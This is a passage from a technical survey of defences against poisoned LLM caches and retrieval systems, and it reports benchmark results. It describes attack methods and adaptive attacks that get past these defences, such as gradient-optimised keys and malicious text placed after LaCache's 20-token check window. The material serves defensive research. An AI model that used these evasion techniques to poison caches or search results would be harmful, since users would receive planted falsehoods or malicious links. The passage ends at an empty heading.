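Adding the Answer Check reduced attack success, even though a text must then meet two conditions to be rejected instead of one. The check removes enough false alarms for the operator to use a lower η within the same 5% limit. In a test on KCA, the class with machine-optimised strings, attack success was 3.2% with Deletion Gain alone and 0.9% after the researchers added the Answer Check and reset the cut-offs.

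### Results on poisoned caches

On the common test set, the combined method did much better against fluent attacks than any change to how two vectors are compared. The table gives percentages, and the attack success rates are for a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

| | CAP | SCP | KCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned entries blocked, 5% false positives | 82.0 | 95.6 | 98.2 |
| Poisoned entries blocked, 1% false positives | 57.9 | 83.7 | 90.5 |
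| Attack success with no defence | 30.0 | 80.2 | 91.6 |
| Attack success with the defence | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Key salting blocked far fewer of the fluent entries than Deletion Gain did, but it is still slightly better on KCA. An operator worried mainly about machine-optimised strings would therefore benefit little from Deletion Gain.

The 82.0% for CAP understates how well the defence prevents harm. The defence let through about 144 of the 800 entries, but only about five of those delivered a poisoned answer. In a separate test on the CAP matches that would have caused harm, the defence blocked 97.9%, compared with 61.5% for the classifier trained on the embeddings alone.

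CAP entries that fused the question and the residual into a single clause were the hardest to detect. The defence blocked 69.9% of them, compared with 92.9% of those that put the residual at the end. Fusing also made the attack less effective, with a success rate of 17.3% before any defence, compared with 35.6%. The most successful SCP attack after the defence was the template that only introduces the false answer after the question, which still worked 6.4% of the time.

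Checking a match takes a median of 0.021 milliseconds for CAP, 0.060 for SCP and 0.115 for KCA. Checks are fast because the cache embeds all the shortened versions when it stores the key, leaving only a few multiplications and a comparison of word lists for later. Storing these versions takes 15 extra embeddings per CAP entry, or about 11 kilobytes, and 135 per KCA entry, or about 104 kilobytes. CAP entries for a million short keys would take about 11 gigabytes with this embedding model, and more with a model that produces longer vectors.

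The results are weaker on other models and data. On CAP, the block rate was 79.8% with the embedding model bge, 73.5% with gte and 70.5% with MiniLM. On a new set of 3,586 CAP entries based on Quora question pairs, it was 65%, only 14 percentage points above the 51% achieved by the simpler method of raising the cosine threshold. On the original CAP entries, the advantage was 58 points. Since many CAP attacks fail anyway, the loss of actual protection may be smaller than the drop in block rates.

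The method doesn't reliably fix the ordinary mistakes that caches make. Zhang, Yao and colleagues replayed real prompts without attacks and found that the defence rejected 5.0% to 5.9% of valid matches. The other rates they report imply that it removed about 35% of the invalid matches among the chat prompts but only about 3% among a set of search queries. On those queries it rejected a larger share of valid matches than of invalid ones, which slightly increased the share of wrong answers. It may miss such errors because two questions about different things need not contain any residual for it to remove.

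### Attackers who know about the deletion search

Zhang, Yao and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the defence. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | No defence | Deletion Gain and Answer Check |
|---|---|---|
| Residual after the question | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| Residual repeated in several places | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| Residual spread through the question | 0.0 | 0.0 |
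| Rewriting guided by the defence's scores | 26.2 | 2.5 |
| Gradient attack on a known query | 58.7 | 8.7 |

Spreading the residual through the question made it harder to detect, lowering the block rate to 64.5%. But the LLM never gave the planted answer, so this version of the attack would fail even against an unprotected cache. The researchers see a general trade-off, since a residual strong enough to control the answer tends to be easy to find by deletion.

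The fourth attack was a harder test of that trade-off because the attacker knew the segmentation, the rule and the cut-offs. The attacker wrote 12 keys for each of 200 target questions and saw the Deletion Gain of the first keys before writing the rest. The defence accepted 16.2% of the matching keys in the first round and 22.4% in the second. Among the accepted keys, the share that planted the wrong answer rose from 0.70% to 1.65%. Both rates are low, but they were rising when the test stopped, so an attacker with more rounds might do better than 2.5%.

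The gradient attack did best. It used the embedding model's weights to search for a key that matched well and showed little sign of a residual. It also used the exact wording of the victim's query, which the attacker does not have under the original threat model. This assumption is more realistic than it sounds, because many people phrase short factual questions in the same few ways. The 8.7% success rate is an average over six settings with 48 targets each, and the attack succeeded on three to six targets per setting. These are too few successes to estimate the rate precisely, but they show that an attacker can get past the defence.

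### Masking or splitting a passage

In a search engine, deletion may have the opposite effect on a planted passage. The attacker's message is often unrelated to the query, and a short added string gives the passage its high score, so deleting that string should make the score fall sharply. RAGMask, one of the two defences in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025), relies on this drop. It retrieves somewhat more top results than it needs and masks one short segment of each passage at a time. If masking a segment lowers the similarity by at least a set amount, RAGMask removes that segment. It then ranks the passages again by their remaining text.

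The chosen amount matters because a genuine passage about the Matterhorn will also score lower without the word "Matterhorn". RAGMask treats all passages the same way, so a genuine one can lose its most relevant words. It must also run the embedding model again for every segment of every candidate. Ten candidates of 200 tokens each, split into ten-token segments, require 200 runs per query.

RAGPart, the other defence, does most of its computation before the search. It splits each document into N fragments, embeds them separately, and averages the embeddings of every possible group of k fragments. The search runs once for each group and keeps the documents that appear most often. With five fragments and groups of three, there are ten groups. If two fragments contain adversarial text, nine of the ten groups include at least one of them, but only three include both. If averaging neutralises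 a single adversarial fragment, the attacker controls only those three groups, too few to win the vote. The averages take little computation, but the operator has to store ten embeddings per document instead of one.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences with four retrieval models on Natural Questions and a financial collection. Both reduced the success of optimised strings and of a simple attack that copies the query into the passage, which a perplexity filter missed. RAGPart was slightly better at stopping attacks, and RAGMask did less damage to ordinary search results.

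### ProGRank

In *ProGRank*, Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026) leave the passage unchanged and look for instability inside the embedding model. They hypothesise that an optimised passage gets much of its score from a few features that small disturbances can switch off, whereas a genuine passage's score depends on many features. They don't claim that every adversarial passage is unstable.

ProGRank computes the similarity between each query and passage 20 times. Each time, it randomly hides about 10% of the passage's tokens and turns on dropout, which randomly sets some of the model's internal values to zero. It then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the similarity would change if the parameters of one small normalising component changed slightly, without actually changing the model. It uses only this component because calculating gradients for the whole model would take too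 long.

ProGRank derives two warning signs from these gradients. Let g₁, …, g_R be the gradients from R runs and ḡ their average. The first sign is low consistency:

consistency = ‖ḡ‖ / √( (‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_R‖²) / R )

Consistency is 1 if all the gradients are the same and falls towards 0 as they cancel out. The first penalty is the negative logarithm of consistency.

The second sign is high dispersion, based on how far each run is from the average:

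deviation of run r = ‖g_r − ḡ‖ / ‖ḡ‖

ProGRank converts each deviation d into a stability score, e^(−4d), and takes the value at the lowest tenth of the runs, so a few unstable runs are enough to reveal a problem. If that value is c, ProGRank computes −log(c) / c and compresses the result so that the penalty can't exceed 6. The final score is

s − gate × (consistency penalty + dispersion penalty), where gate = 1 / (1 + e^(μ − s))

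Here, s is the original cosine, and μ is roughly the eighth-highest score among the 50 candidates. The gate is meant to concentrate the penalties on passages that could reach the top results.

In an invented example, a fragile feature contributes (0, 3) to the gradient in 80% of runs and nothing in the rest, while the stable features always contribute (1, 0). The average gradient is (1, 2.4) and the consistency is 0.91, so the consistency penalty is only 0.10. But in the runs without the fragile feature, the deviation is 0.92 and the dispersion penalty is about 5.8. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that removing the dispersion penalty weakened the defence more than removing the consistency penalty.

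The example also suggests that the gate is less selective than intended. Cosines usually differ from μ by a few tenths at most, and a difference of 0.3 raises the gate only from 0.50 to 0.57. The formula therefore applies about half the penalty to almost every passage. Half of 5.8 is far more than any likely difference between two cosines, so instability can outweigh relevance in the ranking.

When the operator can't get gradients from the deployed model, as when a commercial service returns only vectors, ProGRank can use a different model as a surrogate. This can work only if passages that are unstable in one model also tend to be unstable in the other. None of the results below measure this variant separately.

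### How well ProGRank works

Yin and colleagues tested ProGRank on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, and on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. They sampled 100 queries from each, with 50 genuine passages per query, and used three retrieval models. An LLM then answered from the top five results. The attacks were PoisonedRAG, LIAR-RAG and Joint-GCG, all in versions that optimise tokens. A second LLM judged whether each attack succeeded. The table shows percentages averaged over the three attacks. GRADA, another reranking method, builds a graph of the retrieved passages.

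| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 91.2 | 75.6 | 89.1 |
| Attack success, GRADA | 8.1 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Attack success, ProGRank | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack success, ProGRank, adaptive attacks | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Correct answers under attack, no defence | 0.9 | 16.5 | 8.1 |
| Correct answers under attack, GRADA | 28.6 | 56.7 | 42.6 |
| Correct answers under attack, ProGRank | 39.0 | 38.2 | 44.7 |

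ProGRank stopped more attacks than GRADA but left far fewer correct answers on Natural Questions. Without any attack, it lowered the score for word overlap with the correct answer from 44.0 to 30.4 on HotpotQA and from 23.5 to 20.2 on MS MARCO, and raised exact matches on Natural Questions from 17.5% to 22.5%. The MS MARCO and Natural Questions results have a wide spread.

ProGRank's zero success rates should be read with some caution. When an attack counted as successful if the response contained the false answer and not the correct one, ProGRank's reported average on MS MARCO was 3.3%, which is higher than its rates for all three attacks (0.0%, 1.1% and 0.0%) and so can't be their average. Several of ProGRank's results also have standard deviations that fit only a sample of ten yes-or-no outcomes, such as 0.516 for an accuracy of 0.400, while those for the other defences fit samples of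 between 23 and 100. This isn't conclusive, because the results are averages over several models. But if some of the zeros come from ten trials, an attack that works a quarter of the time would still produce a zero about 6% of the time.

The choice of attacks may also have favoured ProGRank in its tests. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* reviews 21 published tests of defences against poisoned search results, not including ProGRank, and finds that at least eight used planted passages containing the exact target question. When the researchers deleted the copied question from the original PoisonedRAG passages, 93% still reached the search results, but the miss rate of one published filter rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. The LIAR-RAG and Joint-GCG passages in the ProGRank tests also appear to include the query, so those tests are worth repeating without it.

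ProGRank took an average of 4.73 seconds per query, compared with 0.90 for GRADA. Twenty runs on each of more than 50 passages require over 1,000 gradient calculations. Yin and colleagues suggest running an ordinary search first and probing only the best candidates, which would keep the computation from growing with the collection. A delay of several seconds may be acceptable in a research assistant that already takes a minute to answer, but not in a search box.

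### Storage, computation and assumptions

Deletion Gain does nearly all its computation when a key enters the cache, and it needs only the vectors that an embedding service returns. ProGRank stores nothing extra, but it has to repeat its computation for every query, and its main version needs the model's weights. A cache is useful only if it answers almost immediately, so only Deletion Gain's approach of computing in advance suits it.

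The two methods also depend on different weaknesses in the attack. Deletion Gain assumes that the attacker added something separable to a faithful rewrite of the question. It fails if the LLM already answers some honest phrasing of the question wrongly, because the attacker can then store that phrasing without adding anything. ProGRank assumes that the attacker's passage has an unstable score. A fluent passage that simply discusses the query's subject should have a stable score, and there is no obvious reason for its gradients to look unusual.

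Neither method can easily replace the other. A good search result is usually much longer than the query and covers more, so deleting everything except the most relevant sentence would often raise the score of a legitimate passage. Deletion Gain would therefore produce many false alarms in search, and the Answer Check couldn't correct them because a passage has no stored answer. In a cache, ProGRank might detect the optimised strings in KCA, but probably not the fluent keys in CAP and SCP, whose match with the victim's question is unlikely to be fragile.

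Pathmanathan and colleagues give an example from search that defeats all of these methods. For a question about France's capital, the passage "The capital of France is Berlin" scores high because, like a true answer, it is about the right subject. No word in it is there to manipulate the embedding, so changing the text or the model slightly would not reveal any manipulation.

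## Asking a second scorer or checking the answer

An operator can also score each text with a second, different method and accept it only if both scores are high enough. The second method has to make different mistakes from the first, but it doesn't have to be better. If two scorers each accept half of all adversarial texts and their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter of the texts pass both. If they accept the same texts, half still pass, as with one scorer.

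Adding a second scorer may do harm, because honest texts also have to pass both. Two scorers that each reject 5% of honest texts can together reject up to 10%. To stay within a limit of 5%, the operator has to loosen the cut-offs, which lets more adversarial text through.

How often two scorers make the same mistake also depends on the attacker. A text built to fool one scorer may well not fool another, but an attacker who knows about both can look for a text that fools both.

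### Word matching

BM25, the cheapest candidate, ignores meaning and counts shared words. It scores a document by adding up one term for each word w of the query:

IDF(w) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times w occurs in the document, L is the document's length divided by the average length, and k₁ and b are constants, often about 1.2 and 0.75. IDF(w), the inverse document frequency, is high for rare words and low for common ones. However often a document repeats a word, that word's contribution to the score stays below (k₁ + 1) × IDF(w), which is 2.2 × IDF(w) when k₁ is 1.2.

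This ceiling helps explain why Zhong and colleagues fooled BM25 on 0% of queries. The 50 passages they built to maximise the BM25 score over groups of queries only repeat tokens, such as one with "what" 50 times. With a common formula for IDF, a word found in a tenth of 2.6 million passages has an IDF of 2.3, so repeating it adds at most 5.1 points. A single mention of a name found in only 100 passages adds about 10. A passage meant to rank first for many different questions would need the rare words from all of them, and it is too short to hold them. The passages built against the embedding model Contriever failed to fool BM25 for a similar reason, since they didn't have to contain those words.

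We can't infer much from either result about an attacker who targets one question, because that attacker can copy the question. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* points out that the released code for PoisonedRAG already puts the target question word for word at the start of every planted passage. Every word of the question would raise such a passage's BM25 score, and many genuine answers don't contain all of those words. Even without a copied question, "The capital of France is Berlin" shares its two most informative words with a question about France's capital. BM25 therefore makes similar mistakes to an embedding model on false text about the right subject, although the two make different mistakes on nonsense.

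Many search engines already run both methods, which goes by the name of hybrid search. How much protection this gives depends on how the engine combines the results. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common choice, uses only the document's position in each list:

score = 1 / (60 + embedding rank) + 1 / (60 + BM25 rank)

A document gets no score from a list it doesn't appear in. An adversarial passage that ranks first by embedding but is missing from the BM25 list scores 1/61 (0.016), so it ranks below a passage that is 40th in both lists, which scores 0.020. But if only a few passages appear in both lists, the adversarial one still reaches the top ten. The other common method rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted sum. With a weight of 0.7 on the embedding, a perfect similarity score contributes 0.7 by itself, which is more than the total for a legitimate passage that scores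 0.6 on both.

Operators mostly use hybrid search to find passages that one of the methods would miss, so it is designed to tolerate a low score from either. Requiring a minimum BM25 score would be stricter, but it would also remove legitimate passages that answer the question in different words, and finding those is the main reason to use embeddings. Word matching is even less suitable for a cache, because a poisoned key often contains the victim's question nearly word for word, while a legitimate paraphrase may share only a few words with it.

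### Agreement among embedding models

A second embedding model takes more compute than BM25 but handles paraphrases better. Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested this approach on the common test set for caches. They computed the cosine between key and query with three models (e5, MiniLM and bge) and rejected a match if the lowest of the three fell below a cut-off. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, this blocked 98.6% of the KCA entries, which contain machine-optimised strings, but only 36.1% of SCP and 31.3% of CAP entries, the two classes of fluent attacks.

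The two extra models blocked about three percentage points more of KCA and seven more of CAP than raising the threshold on e5 alone, but one point less of SCP. They helped most against KCA at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the block rate rose from 56.9% to 73.9%. The check adds 20.8 milliseconds to each hit because both extra models have to embed every new query.

Fluent rewrites probably pass a second scorer because every competent model gives them a high score, which is also why they survive key salting. Developers also train embedding models on similar pairs of texts, so different models are likely to score a rewrite similarly.

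A second model often accepts even strings optimised against the first. *LaCache* describes 200 poisoned keys optimised against the model BGE-large, all of which matched the victim's question there. It then tests them on other models, with thresholds loose enough to accept all 500 honest paraphrases. The keys still matched 65.0% of the time on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, 59.5% on gte-small, 38.5% on e5-small-v2 and 23.0% on MiniLM. They also contained the victim's question, which presumably helped them transfer. An attacker who knows which models a cache uses could optimise a string against all of them together, but neither of these tests covers that case.

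### Reading both texts together

An embedding model processes each text separately, so what it retains about a passage can't depend on the query. A cross-encoder takes the two texts joined into a single input and outputs one score. Each token's vector can depend on the tokens of both texts, so the score can reflect that a key mentions 1945 and the query doesn't, even if separate embeddings would have blurred that detail.

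The disadvantage of a cross-encoder is that an operator can't compute anything about a passage in advance. Comparing one query with the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO would take 8.8 million runs of the model. Search engines therefore retrieve a short list by embedding and use a cross-encoder, called a reranker in this role, to reorder it.

A reranker should make different mistakes on nonsense than an embedding model does. The attack that uses a vector near the mean of the query vectors doesn't carry over to a cross-encoder, which has no fixed vector for each query that an attacker could average. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, an ICML 2026 paper, finds that reranking can make earlier attacks much less effective, but it also proposes a stronger attack.

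BLEURT, a translation metric that reads both texts together as a reranker does, gave high scores to a German hotel review whatever the reference, so a text can score highly against any other with this kind of model too. Developers also train rerankers to recognise relevance. A passage that names Berlin as France's capital directly answers a question about the capital, so a reranker may prefer it to a true passage that mentions Paris only in passing.

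A cross-encoder can also check cache matches. Zhang, Yao and colleagues used a small one for natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. They estimated the probability that the query follows from the key, and vice versa, and took the lower of the two. A key that adds an instruction doesn't fully follow from the victim's plain question, so the lower probability should be small.

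At 5% false positives, this blocked 68.5% of CAP, 67.5% of SCP and 87.8% of KCA. It is about twice as good as three embedding models on the fluent attacks and worse on the optimised strings, so its mistakes differ from theirs. But its results depend heavily on the cut-off. At 10% false positives it blocks 84.8% of CAP, almost as much as Deletion Gain, but at 1% it blocks 26.4%, less than half as much as Deletion Gain.

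Using the same kind of model to compare passages with each other works less well. One published defence looks for contradictions among the retrieved passages and keeps the largest group that has none. When *Ranking Is Not Deciding* tested this defence on four collections with fixed settings, the defence rejected 42.0% of the legitimate documents and took 7.3 seconds per query on an ordinary desktop processor. It compares passages in pairs, and ten passages make 45 pairs. It also assumes that legitimate passages outnumber planted ones, but PoisonedRAG plants five per question, enough to fill the top five results with passages that agree.

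### Detecting poison inside the reranker

A reranker's final score answers only the question of relevance, but the values inside the model may carry other information, such as whether a passage matches the query in an unusual way. Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, use these internal values, called activations, to detect planted passages. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having an LLM answer from search results.) Their method, CEG-RAG, works in three stages:

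1. The cross-encoder processes the query together with each retrieved chunk of text, and CEG-RAG records the activations.
2. A detector estimates whether the set of chunks as a whole is poisoned and which chunks are responsible.
3. If it finds poison, CEG-RAG removes the riskiest chunks and replaces them with others, so the LLM still gets the same amount of text.

The detector uses multi-instance learning, a technique for grouped data. Typically a label applies to the whole group, and the model has to learn which members account for it. This suits the problem because one planted chunk is enough to spoil an answer.

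Moradi and colleagues tested CEG-RAG on MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. It detected more than 85% of poisoned sets and located more than 88.4% of the poisoned chunks, and they describe its false-positive rates as very low. Attack success fell by 88.74% on average. If that is a relative reduction, roughly one in nine otherwise successful attacks still worked. The results held when they changed the reranker.

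These figures are good, but they come from a single poisoning attack, and a detector that learns from examples may learn incidental features of those examples. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, a different learned detector missed none of the planted medical passages until the researchers padded them to normal length with shuffled words, after which it missed 98.6%. Copied questions may be another such clue, since the filter discussed earlier did much worse once the researchers deleted them. CEG-RAG may not depend on these clues, but a test with passages of normal length and no copied question would be much more convincing.

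### An LLM as judge

An LLM can read both texts and follow instructions about what to look for. In the common test set, the LLM judge received the cache key and the new query, with two worked examples, and classified the stored entry as safe or unsafe to reuse. With the commercial model DeepSeek-v4-flash, Zhang, Yao and colleagues sampled ten verdicts per match and used the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the score. With the smaller open model Qwen3-8B, they used the probabilities of the two verdicts instead. The table gives the percentage of poisoned entries that each judge blocked at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

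| | CAP | SCP | KCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, key and query | 72.3 | 69.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek, key, query and stored answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, key and query | 41.4 | 23.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, key, query and stored answer | 14.8 | 6.3 | 94.5 |

DeepSeek without the answer did best of the rival defences against the fluent attacks, though SCP still succeeded 23.6% of the time. DeepSeek's scores are very coarse, because ten verdicts allow only eleven values. If too many honest matches get ten "unsafe" verdicts out of ten, no cut-off can reject anything without exceeding the limit on rejected honest matches. This already happens for CAP and SCP when the limit is 2%. The 95% confidence interval for the SCP block rate runs from zero to 81.4%.

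The zeros in the table have the same cause. With access to the stored answer, DeepSeek gave ten "unsafe" verdicts to 30.1% of the honest matches in the question collection used for CAP and SCP. Perhaps the judge began to flag answers that were merely incomplete or mistaken. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge also blocked nothing at a 5% limit when the prompt told it to flag only wording that steers the answer. An operator who uses a judge should test it on honest traffic before adding to its input.

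The judge took 4.4 seconds per hit. The measurements in *LaCache* imply that a 35-billion-parameter model on two fast graphics processors can write a 256-token answer in about 1.3 seconds. The hardware and models differ, but a cache loses most of its purpose if it takes several seconds to decide whether to reuse an answer. Asking the judge for one verdict instead of ten would be faster. A single call flagged about 75% of both fluent classes and all of KCA, with false-positive rates of 7.6% and 1.0% on the two question collections. The Qwen3-8B judge takes only 46.6 milliseconds, but its results on SCP are worse than those of a higher cosine threshold, which adds no time.

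Judges are best at catching attacks that contain something recognizable as an attack. In search, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that LLM-based detection is highly effective against planted instructions but hardly affects the paper's own attacks. One reason may be that those passages present the false claim as a recent correction, as an honest update would. A judge that doesn't know the true answer has nothing in the text to flag.

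### Comparing the cached answer with a fresh one

A cache operator can check a stored answer against the start of a freshly generated one. In *LaCache*, whenever a new query matches a stored key, an LLM writes only the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer. The cache embeds these and the first 20 tokens of the stored answer, and serves the stored answer only if the two embeddings are similar enough. Otherwise, the LLM finishes the fresh answer.

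The fresh tokens depend on the victim's query and the LLM, not on the attacker. The attacker's stored answer has to both resemble those tokens and be harmful.

*LaCache* turns this tension into a theorem with two assumptions. Let x be the victim's query, x* the poisoned key, f(x) and f(x*) their answers, and d a distance between embeddings, such as one minus the cosine. The assumption of semantic separability is that the two answers differ substantially:

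d(f(x*), f(x)) > δ₂ / C

Here δ₂ is a distance beyond which texts count as unrelated, and C is a constant between 0 and 1. The assumption of prefix coherency is that the beginnings of the answers preserve enough of that difference. If f_k means the first k tokens of an answer, and n is the length of the shorter answer, then

d(f_k(x*), f_k(x)) > ε^(n − k) × d(f(x*), f(x))

for some constant ε between 0 and 1. Combining the two lines shows that the beginnings are more than δ₂ apart whenever ε^(n − k) is at least C, which holds if

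k > n − ⌊log_ε C⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The theorem's version of the cache compares hashes of the embeddings, and two texts more than δ₂ apart get the same hash with a probability below p₂. LaCache therefore detects such an attack with a probability of at least 1 − p₂.

The proof is correct but depends heavily on its assumptions. If C is 0.5 and the shorter answer has 60 tokens, any window is long enough when ε is 0.99, but the window needs at least 48 tokens when ε is 0.95. An attack whose answer is close to the true one violates separability, so the theorem gives no guarantee against it.

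Both assumptions held well when the researchers checked them on SCP attacks that tell the LLM to ignore the question and print something else. With their default embedding model, BGE-large, δ₂ is 0.30, and more than 95% of the poisoned answers were further than that from the genuine ones. The distance between the first 20 tokens was on average 93% to 101% of the distance between the full answers.

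The measured protection is also strong. The table shows attack hit rates in percent for the default models, again excluding failed injections. The judge here is a Gemma model that classifies queries as adversarial or benign.

| | KCA | SCP, print | SCP, ignore and print | SCP, false background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80 | 91 | 95 | 97 |
| LLM judge | 1 | 47 | 44 | 87 |
| LaCache | 0 | 4 | 1 | 14 |

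LaCache outperformed the judge and the perplexity filters on every attack in the comparison. It lowered the hit rate for honest paraphrases by seven points, from 100% to 93%, while the judge lowered it by one. With other combinations of LLM and embedding model, LaCache lowered it by nine or ten points. The hit rate also fell to 87.9% when the LLM sampled its wording more freely and to 87.7% when people added different small talk to the same question, since both change how an answer begins.

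Most of those rejections look avoidable. When the researchers checked only matches with a query similarity between 0.80 and 0.90, and accepted anything higher without checking, the honest hit rate was 98.2% and the attack hit rates stayed below 1%. They say this result supports checking every match, because nearly all the attacks fell within that range. But the attacks fell there at least partly because the optimiser stopped once it reached a similarity of 0.85. An attacker who knew that matches above 0.90 went unchecked would keep optimising, so checking every match is still safer, though the experiment didn't test such an attacker.

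Generating the 20 tokens takes 68.6 milliseconds with a technique that drafts several tokens at once, or 50.0 milliseconds with a separate small model as the drafter. The researchers estimate that LaCache saves 73% to 97% as much computing time as an ordinary cache. It works best for long answers. If answers have only 32 tokens and one query in ten finds a match, LaCache uses slightly more computing time than having no cache.

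### Attacks that know about the first 20 tokens

The researchers also optimised keys to match the victim's query, imitate the beginning of the genuine answer and still deliver the attacker's text. Only 4 of 200 SCP attacks passed both checks, and none of 200 KCA attacks did. Planting many keys improves the attacker's chances, but a 50% chance of success would require over a hundred matching keys, which ordinary monitoring might detect.

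An attacker can more easily let the genuine answer come first. In one series of 200 attempts, the key contained a request for a normal answer followed by the attacker's statement, which typically began around token 43, well past the window. The attack worked end to end 17.0% of the time, and 15.0% of the time without any machine-optimised string, so it needs no special skill.

*LaCache* plays these successes down because the result is rarely convincing. In 29 of the 34 cases, the victim received the complete genuine answer before the harmful text, which often contradicted it. In one, a correct explanation of how children lose their canine teeth ended with the claim that children keep them permanently. This is a fair point about misinformation, but it matters less if the attacker wants to add an advertisement or a malicious link, which doesn't need to contradict anything. A longer window would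 catch more of these attacks but would require generating more of every answer.

### Why another test gave much worse results

Zhang, Yao and colleagues ran LaCache on the common test set and found that it gave far less protection against fluent attacks. All figures are percentages, measured at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

| | CAP | SCP | KCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned entries blocked by LaCache | 39.3 | 36.8 | 100.0 |
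| Attack success with no defence | 30.0 | 80.2 | 91.6 |
| Attack success with LaCache | 5.6 | 44.9 | 0.0 |

For CAP, much of the gap comes from the many entries that never plant a wrong answer. LaCache correctly accepts these, but the block rate counts them as misses. LaCache stopped about 195 (81%) of the roughly 240 CAP entries that would have worked.

That explanation doesn't account for the SCP result. Most SCP entries do plant the wrong answer, yet 56% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded still got through, compared with 1% to 14% in the researchers' own tests on SCP. The two groups used similar templates but different wrong answers. In *LaCache*, the planted text was an advertisement, a refusal, a statement damaging to a brand, a malicious instruction or misinformation, much of which is nothing like a genuine answer. In the common test set, it was a short false answer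 to a factual question, such as the wrong brother of a film star. Such a false sentence can have nearly the same wording as the true one, and so nearly the same embedding.

In two examples from *LaCache*, false answers scored above the default cut-off of 0.70, so LaCache would serve them. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" had a similarity of 0.824 with the beginning of the genuine answer, and an answer giving water's boiling point as 80 degrees Celsius scored 0.827. The honest answers scored 0.969 and 0.952. Raising the cut-off above 0.83 would reject both false answers, but also many honest paraphrases, whose answers had an average similarity of only 0.87.

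The embedding model probably doesn't explain the gap. Zhang, Yao and colleagues repeated the test with BGE-large, the default in *LaCache*, and the AUROC was almost the same as with e5, at about 0.75 for CAP and 0.76 for SCP. The stricter limit on false positives, 5% instead of about 7%, may account for a small part of the gap. Using a smaller LLM for the fresh answers may also account for a small part, if it answers honest paraphrases less consistently.

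The theorem still holds, because an answer that differs by one word isn't semantically distinct in the sense it requires. *LaCache* acknowledges that subtle misinformation falls outside the guarantee but suggests that such misinformation has limited value to an attacker. That seems too optimistic. A wrong dose or bank telephone number changes only a few characters, and either could do more damage than an obvious advertisement.

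An operator could compare the names and numbers in the two beginnings, as well as the embeddings of the beginnings. That would catch Sydney and the 80 degrees if the fresh answer is correct and reaches the relevant word within 20 tokens. But honest answers often mention different details, so this check would also need testing on ordinary traffic.

Another option is to run LaCache together with Deletion Gain, since each can catch some attacks that the other misses. Deletion Gain can catch a false answer that sounds like the true one. It misses a key that exploits a mistake the LLM already makes, but LaCache could catch that key if the victim's own phrasing gets a clearly different answer. Nobody has yet measured how many attacks the pair would stop or how many honest matches it would reject.

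## Training the embedding model to resist

A developer who controls the embedding model can also try to train it to give adversarial texts lower scores. This could protect every task that uses the model without adding a check to each search. But retraining changes the vectors of all texts, so the operator has to embed the whole collection again and choose new thresholds. Operators who buy embeddings from a commercial service can't use this defense, because they can't retrain the model.

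### Adversarial training

Let L(x, y⁺, N) be the contrastive loss described earlier for a text x, a matching text y⁺ and a set N of non-matching texts. Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that make this loss small on average:

min over θ of the average of L_θ(x, y⁺, N)

Adversarial training adds the worst text that a search can find to the non-matching ones:

min over θ of the average of [ max over a in A of L_θ(x, y⁺, N ∪ {a}) ]

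Here A is a set of texts that should not score high against x. The loss rises with the score of a, so the inner step searches A for the text that scores highest. The outer step then adjusts the model to lower that score relative to the score of y⁺. The two steps alternate because each adjustment can create new weaknesses.

Suppose the matching text has a cosine of 0.80 with x, the only non-matching text has a cosine of 0.30, and the constant t in the loss is 0.05. The loss is about 0.00005, so ordinary training has almost nothing to correct. Adding a nonsense string with a cosine of 0.85 as a second non-matching text raises the loss to 1.31.

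The difficulty is deciding which texts to include in A. If A included every text, the inner step would find good paraphrases of y⁺, and training would push them away from x. Nonsense is safe to include. Fluent false text is harder to train against, because the model would need to have learned the capital of France to give "The capital of France is Berlin" a low score.

### The cost of the inner step

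Researchers first used adversarial training on image classifiers, where the inner step takes fairly little compute because a program can change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Words can't be changed slightly, so the program has to search for replacements, and a common vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows about 10²²⁴ texts of 50 tokens. The usual search uses gradients to guess which replacement tokens will raise the loss, then tries them.

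Li, Lupart and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of two hours for one 50-token text on a fast graphics processor. Their own runs, with a newer and faster version of the method, averaged 137 to 770 seconds per document, depending on the collection. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, left adversarial training out of their experiments because a search at every training step would have taken too long.

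The search is faster over vectors than over words. Li, Lupart and colleagues train a second model to recover a document from its token vectors, with about 99% accuracy. Because vectors can change gradually, each gradient step can adjust the whole document at once. The second model then converts the altered vectors back into words. This took 97 to 139 seconds per document, on average about a quarter of the time taken by a search over words.

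That is still slow for training. MS MARCO has about 533,000 training pairs, and generating one adversarial document for each, one after another, would take about two years at this speed. Repeating the inner step after the model changes would take about another two years. A developer could save more time by altering the vectors without converting them back into words, but some of the altered vectors would not correspond to any text, so the model would partly be learning to resist inputs that no attacker can produce.

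### Results of training

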